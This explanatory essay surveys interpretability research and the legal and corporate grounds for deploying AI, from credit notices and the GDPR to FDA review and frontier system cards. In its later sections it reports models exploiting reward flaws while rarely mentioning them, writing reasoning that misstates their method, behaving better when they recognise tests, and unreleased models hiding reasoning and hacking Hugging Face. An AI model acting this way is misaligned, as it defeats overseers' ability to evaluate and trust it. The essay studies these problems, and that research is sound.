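In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in requests unlike the training examples. The SAEs did worse, even though a feature for a general concept should carry over to new cases. The probes also took little compute, and the team cut back its basic research on SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that detectors built on SAE features did not consistently beat simpler ones under difficult conditions. It adds that a better reconstruction score may be a poor guide to usefulness.

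These are fair tests of SAEs as detectors. They are less informative about finding problems nobody has thought of, the kind that worried the researchers in the pneumonia project, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. SAEs have had some success with such problems. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues used SAE features to find and remove a classifier's reliance on gender without data that separated gender from profession.

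Both companies have since changed their priorities. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team described, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems on which it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, where Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main long-term aim had been a full account of the mechanisms, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what led to the attacks. These decisions reflect what the teams think is most useful now and don't show that a full account is impossible.

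### The return to single neurons

While SAEs were losing favour, researchers found that neurons were less tangled than most of them had believed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation is as sparse when described in neurons as in SAE features. If so, researchers may be able to study a model without first training a second network, which introduces its own errors.

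In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles", because a neuron can have a different job in each case. In Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs had developed from a simple one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak firings one includes and on what counts as one job.

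Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the activation as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can fire on many unrelated inputs and still pass their test.

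Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how many neurons matter at once. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron firings in one part of a newer Qwen model raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though telling them from closely related text would be harder.

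*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on how much this simplifies the job. It measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, nobody could read 286,000 of them to understand one token, a problem the hospital readmission model already had with 4,000 terms.

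Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that people wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe in those situations.

Treating an activation as a sum of separate features, as the SAE formula does, is also problematic. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that pushed a model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it he added to the activation. If a direction's strength simply measured how much of a concept was present, adding more of it should have produced more of the same behaviour. Hewitt found this direction through training, so the result shows that such directions exist, but not that models commonly use them.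 Still, anyone who labels a feature at one strength has reason to check whether the label holds at others.

In practical tests, neurons performed about as expected from the SAE results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for finding hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models.

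### Whether a model's written reasoning is true

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning reliably described how they reach the answer, people could read it instead of studying the neurons.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a simple sum shows why they can't assume that. The model answers 36 + 59 correctly, and Ameisen and colleagues traced how. Some features estimate the rough size of the sum, at about 92, while others work out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. (Suppressing the 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.)

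When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate sums through a separate process. So a model can give a false account of its method without trying to deceive.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell on some tasks. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern, only one mentioned it.

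In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

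A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any steps, so these rates may not apply to harder work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test later that year with hints that were difficult to use. When a model had to write out steps to use a hint, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. This supports monitoring written reasoning, as long as models still need to write out steps for difficult tasks.

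That condition is becoming less secure. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models become able to do more without written steps, METR's result is reassuring for fewer tasks.

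Researchers are therefore trying to read the reasoning that a model does not write out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. The technique revealed reasoning that did not appear in the output, so it could help people catch an important omission. However, the paper also describes a much larger volume of automatic processing beneath these concepts.

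### What the percentages measure

Variance explained is a share of the size of the activations, Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, and the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the share of answers in which it mentioned a hint the researchers had planted. None of these percentages is the share of a language model that people understand, and a model could score well on any of them while the behaviour someone cares about remained unexplained.

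For example, suppose that the model with the three-number activation refuses a request whenever that activation has a large enough component in the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6). The "Texas" and "capital city" features are both at right angles to that direction, so the SAE's version of the activation has no component along it and explains none of the refusal, even though it accounts for about 97% of the activation's size.

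In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. This can happen when a few features are much stronger or more common than the rest. If 8 features out of 100 account for 72% of the variance, an SAE can explain 72% of the variance by finding only those 8.

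Performance scores can hide the same problem because they are averages. If a model's loss is 2 bits per token, a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 bits per token. The whole rise could come from 1% of tokens, each with a loss 5.8 bits higher. For those tokens, the model would give the correct token about 1/56 of the probability it did before. They might be the tokens in which it refuses a dangerous request.

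A more direct check is to remove the error term on prompts that produce a behaviour, such as refusal, and see whether the behaviour persists. If the model stops refusing, the error contained something that its refusals depend on. If it still refuses, the features are enough to produce a refusal on those prompts, and researchers can change them one at a time to find out which ones matter.

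## What regulators and developers accept as grounds for release

Researchers can't yet run such checks on every behaviour that matters in a large language model, and banks, hospitals and AI companies deploy AI systems without waiting for the checks. Some of the rules below require an institution to give people reasons for its decisions, and others require evidence that a system performs well.

| Rule | What the institution must provide | Who receives it | When |
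|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | The main reasons for a refusal | The applicant | After the decision |
| EU data protection law | An explanation of how the person's data led to the result | The person, on request | After the decision |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person, on request | After the decision |
| US medical device law | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | The Food and Drug Administration | Before sale |

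Only the last of these rules requires anyone to get permission before deploying a system. The others can still prevent deployment if the institution can't provide the required explanation.

### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an application to state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the lender can't just say the applicant's score was too low, but doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

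The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the rule. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to name factors that they actually used, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. It also accepts more than one way of picking the principal reasons from a scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 60 (invented figures):

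| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 35 | 40 |

The first method gives length of residence as the main reason, because the applicant is 20 points short there. The second gives income, where the gap is 30 points. Both notices would be lawful and accurate, but the applicant could read one as advice to wait and the other as advice to earn more. An opaque model doesn't have separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one has to estimate the contributions with a method like SHAP, whose results also depend on the comparison group.

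In 2022 the CFPB warned lenders that they can't excuse themselves because their technology is "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new" (quoted in CU Times, *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022). According to Wipfli's *Do your adverse action notices meet compliance requirements?*, this meant that a lender who can't work out the principal reasons for an adverse decision shouldn't use the system.

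The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute their content. The duty survived the withdrawal because it comes from the statute and the regulation. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued a new circular with much the same message on 5 May 2026.

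Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that, since 21 July 2026, the regulation has not included the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules by using a practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group, even unintentionally. The notice duty remains "fully intact", according to Hudson Cook's *Sharpen Your Edge Highlights from the Data Edge*. Lenders must therefore still give reasons in each case, but they face fewer requirements on their results across groups. This is an odd choice for opaque models, because their results across groups are easier to check than the reasons for their decisions.

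### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person seriously affected by a fully automated decision, whether or not it concerns credit, can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided what this phrase requires. The full judgment is available on BAILII, a legal database.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain personal data equal weight. The score it disclosed showed that she was a very good risk, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

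The Court of Justice held that the woman the agency had scored was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could easily understand, however complex the system. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had thought that the agency should give her the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores so that she could check hers. The Court of Justice disagreed, and said the Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

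The ruling doesn't require lenders to use interpretable models, because they can rerun an opaque one with different inputs to see what would have changed the result. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation made up afterwards.

The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them. The Court of Justice left most of the checking to officials. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria can't keep a general rule that trade secrets come first. The customer can check her personal data but may have to rely on someone else to check the explanation. This only partly satisfies Cordasco and Véliz, who thought people must be able to check an explanation themselves.

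The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same court held that an agency's credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The European Commission later proposed changes to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which the campaign group EDRi thought would weaken the rule. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states in 2026 left the proposal out.

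### Article 86 and its timetable

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, provides the explanation, not the company that built it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR.

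The right covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and creditworthiness checks. It's less clear when people can start using it. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for this right. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. A bank could therefore argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until then, so the right doesn't yet apply to them.

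Under the 2026 regulation, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline of August 2030. A private bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged may therefore never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require one.

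### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly asks whether a medical device works. Manufacturers of AI devices have to describe the model and the data used to develop it, but they don't have to explain why a trained network produces a particular output.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. The manufacturer had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, with minimum targets set in advance. It found about 87% of the patients who had the disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared about 90% of those who didn't, against a target of 82.5%.

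At a clinic where 100 of 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease, a program with those rates would miss about 13 of those 100 and refer about 90 people without it to a specialist. Whether those errors are acceptable depends on the follow-up care. A specialist examines everyone the program flags, and the others have another test a year later. The FDA's decision therefore relied on the clinic's procedures as well as the program's accuracy.

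Most AI devices take an easier route, known as 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. This often requires much weaker evidence than a trial. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues examined public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 126 of them, the manufacturers had reported only tests on data collected earlier, and for 93 there was no public report of testing at more than one site. A network that recognises the hospital instead of the disease could pass a test that uses previously collected data from a single site.

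Models also change more often than most devices. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan in which the manufacturer states what it will change in future and which tests the new version must pass. The manufacturer can then retrain the model within that plan without a new application. Here again the FDA accepts tests in place of an explanation, since nobody has to predict what retraining will do to the weights.

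In one respect, though, US device law does reward explanation. Under a 2016 act, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption. When software does qualify, the doctor's judgement replaces the FDA's review. This expects a lot of doctors, since explanations have often failed to help people notice when an AI system is wrong.

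### How developers justify releasing a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable language models available, has no single intended use to test it against. Its developer usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. In these reports, developers mostly argue either that the model can't do a certain kind of serious harm, or that it might be able to but the safeguards make the harm unlikely.

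Anthropic had to switch from the first argument to the second in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In a small trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, either with the model's help or with only the internet. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high on average. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it hadn't concluded that it was. Under its policy at the time, it therefore released the model with stronger protections, including programs that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the weights. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause serious biological harm.

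Behavioural tests check for other dangers, such as the model deceiving users or cooperating with obviously harmful requests. Monitoring after release can reveal misuse that nobody tested for. All of this evidence concerns the model's behaviour rather than its internal mechanisms.

The FDA decides whether a medical device may go on sale, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether their tests are good enough. The EU has moved some way towards outside supervision. The European Commission says providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Most have signed a code of practice under which they tell the Commission's AI Office, before release, why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, but the code doesn't require them to explain the model's mechanism.

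### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models classify 1,000 conversations as one or the other. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.92.

Recognising a test isn't misconduct. A learner driver knows when an examiner is in the car and may drive just as carefully on other days, but the examiner can't tell from the test alone. This weakens the second premise of the argument from test results, that the tested cases resemble the cases in use. Even if the wording is identical, any sign of a test that the model detects is a difference between the two, and it may affect the model's behaviour.

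Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of 1,000 real conversations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 3,000 test conversations, the testers have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If it recognises 80% of them, only 600 can show the behaviour, and the chance falls to 45%. The testers can't correct for this unless they know how many tests the model recognised, and its answers may not show this.

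A system may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers noticed only when they measured the exhaust on the road. Training can produce a similar difference in a language model without anyone intending it. Researchers can also measure how a model behaves after release, but the public is already using it by then.

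### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic had to deal with the model recognising when it was being tested. The model misbehaved much less than its predecessors in tests for deception and other misconduct. But in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester, it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only when it suspected one.

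The company's interpretability researchers compared the model's features at different stages of training. Some features that had grown stronger seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed features of this kind and repeated the behavioural tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

This was evidence that the tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic said that the finding complicated its reading of some tests but didn't undermine its overall assessment, and it released the model. Inspecting the model didn't change that decision, but it was still useful because repeating the original tests could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

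The experiment doesn't fully separate them either. A model that is less alert to suspicious content may also be easier to trick into helping with a harmful request, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic was also judging its own product, so outside readers have to trust its choice of which features to suppress and how strongly.

### Whether release should wait for understanding

If tests of behaviour can mislead, one possible response is for developers to hold back their most capable models until someone can inspect the mechanism and rule out hidden dangers. Three well-known essays from the spring of 2025 disagree about whether inspection could ever rule them out.

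In "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in a model, somewhat like a brain scan, and that developers would use it when they tested and released their most capable models. But he feared that very powerful AI could arrive first. He proposed speeding up the research and gaining time through export controls on chips, rather than halting releases until the research succeeded. Anthropic sells models, so he had a commercial interest in continuing to release them.

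Amodei's best evidence was an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams identified the objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. This suggests that inspectors need more than conversation, but searching the training data also helped a lot, so the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The teams also knew there was something to find.

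Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that the search for mechanisms was misguided. They pointed to a decade of methods that had promised a lot and delivered little, including the highlighted images that failed simple checks. More fundamentally, they argued that a model with terabytes of parameters probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracking individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted AI researchers to work similarly from the top down, studying patterns across the whole network that correspond to something like honesty.

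If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, requiring a full account of a model's mechanism before release would amount to a permanent ban. But a regulator wouldn't need a full account, and might ask only whether the model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests, which is roughly what Anthropic investigated with Sonnet 4.5 a few months later. Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal also involves looking inside the network. They disagreed with Amodei more about what level of detail is worth studying than about whether outward behaviour is enough.

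Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, doubted that it would ever be reliable enough to certify a model as safe. Although finding a feature for deception is informative, a researcher who doesn't find one can't rule it out, because current methods leave so much of the network unexplained. Nanda thought that testing behaviour had serious weaknesses too, and he recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several, so that one could catch what another missed.

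A second safeguard helps only if it catches dangerous models that the first one misses. Suppose that tests of behaviour miss 20% of dangerous models and inspection misses 50%. If the failures are independent, only 10% get past both. But if researchers can't read any of the dangerous models that pass the tests, 20% still get through. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for the most capable models.

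Nanda's position has held up best so far. His team and Anthropic's have both since turned from seeking a full account of the mechanism to narrower questions. That doesn't settle whether releases should continue in the meantime, because someone could accept everything Nanda wrote and still think that several unreliable safeguards are not enough for a model that could do irreversible harm.

### Doubts inside the companies

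Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of her sources think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

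One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, developers have less reason to rely on a model's written reasoning when they assess it.

The report draws on more than two dozen mostly unnamed people and gives no figure for how many employees share these doubts. It is good evidence of a serious disagreement inside the companies, but outsiders can't use it to judge how dangerous any particular model is.

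In the replies Mills reports, neither company denies the doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In September its alignment lead had written, while quoting an essay by Amodei on the pace of development, that progress was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

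Anthropic also told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." There is already evidence for this. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, but the company still needs grounds for running it on its own computers.
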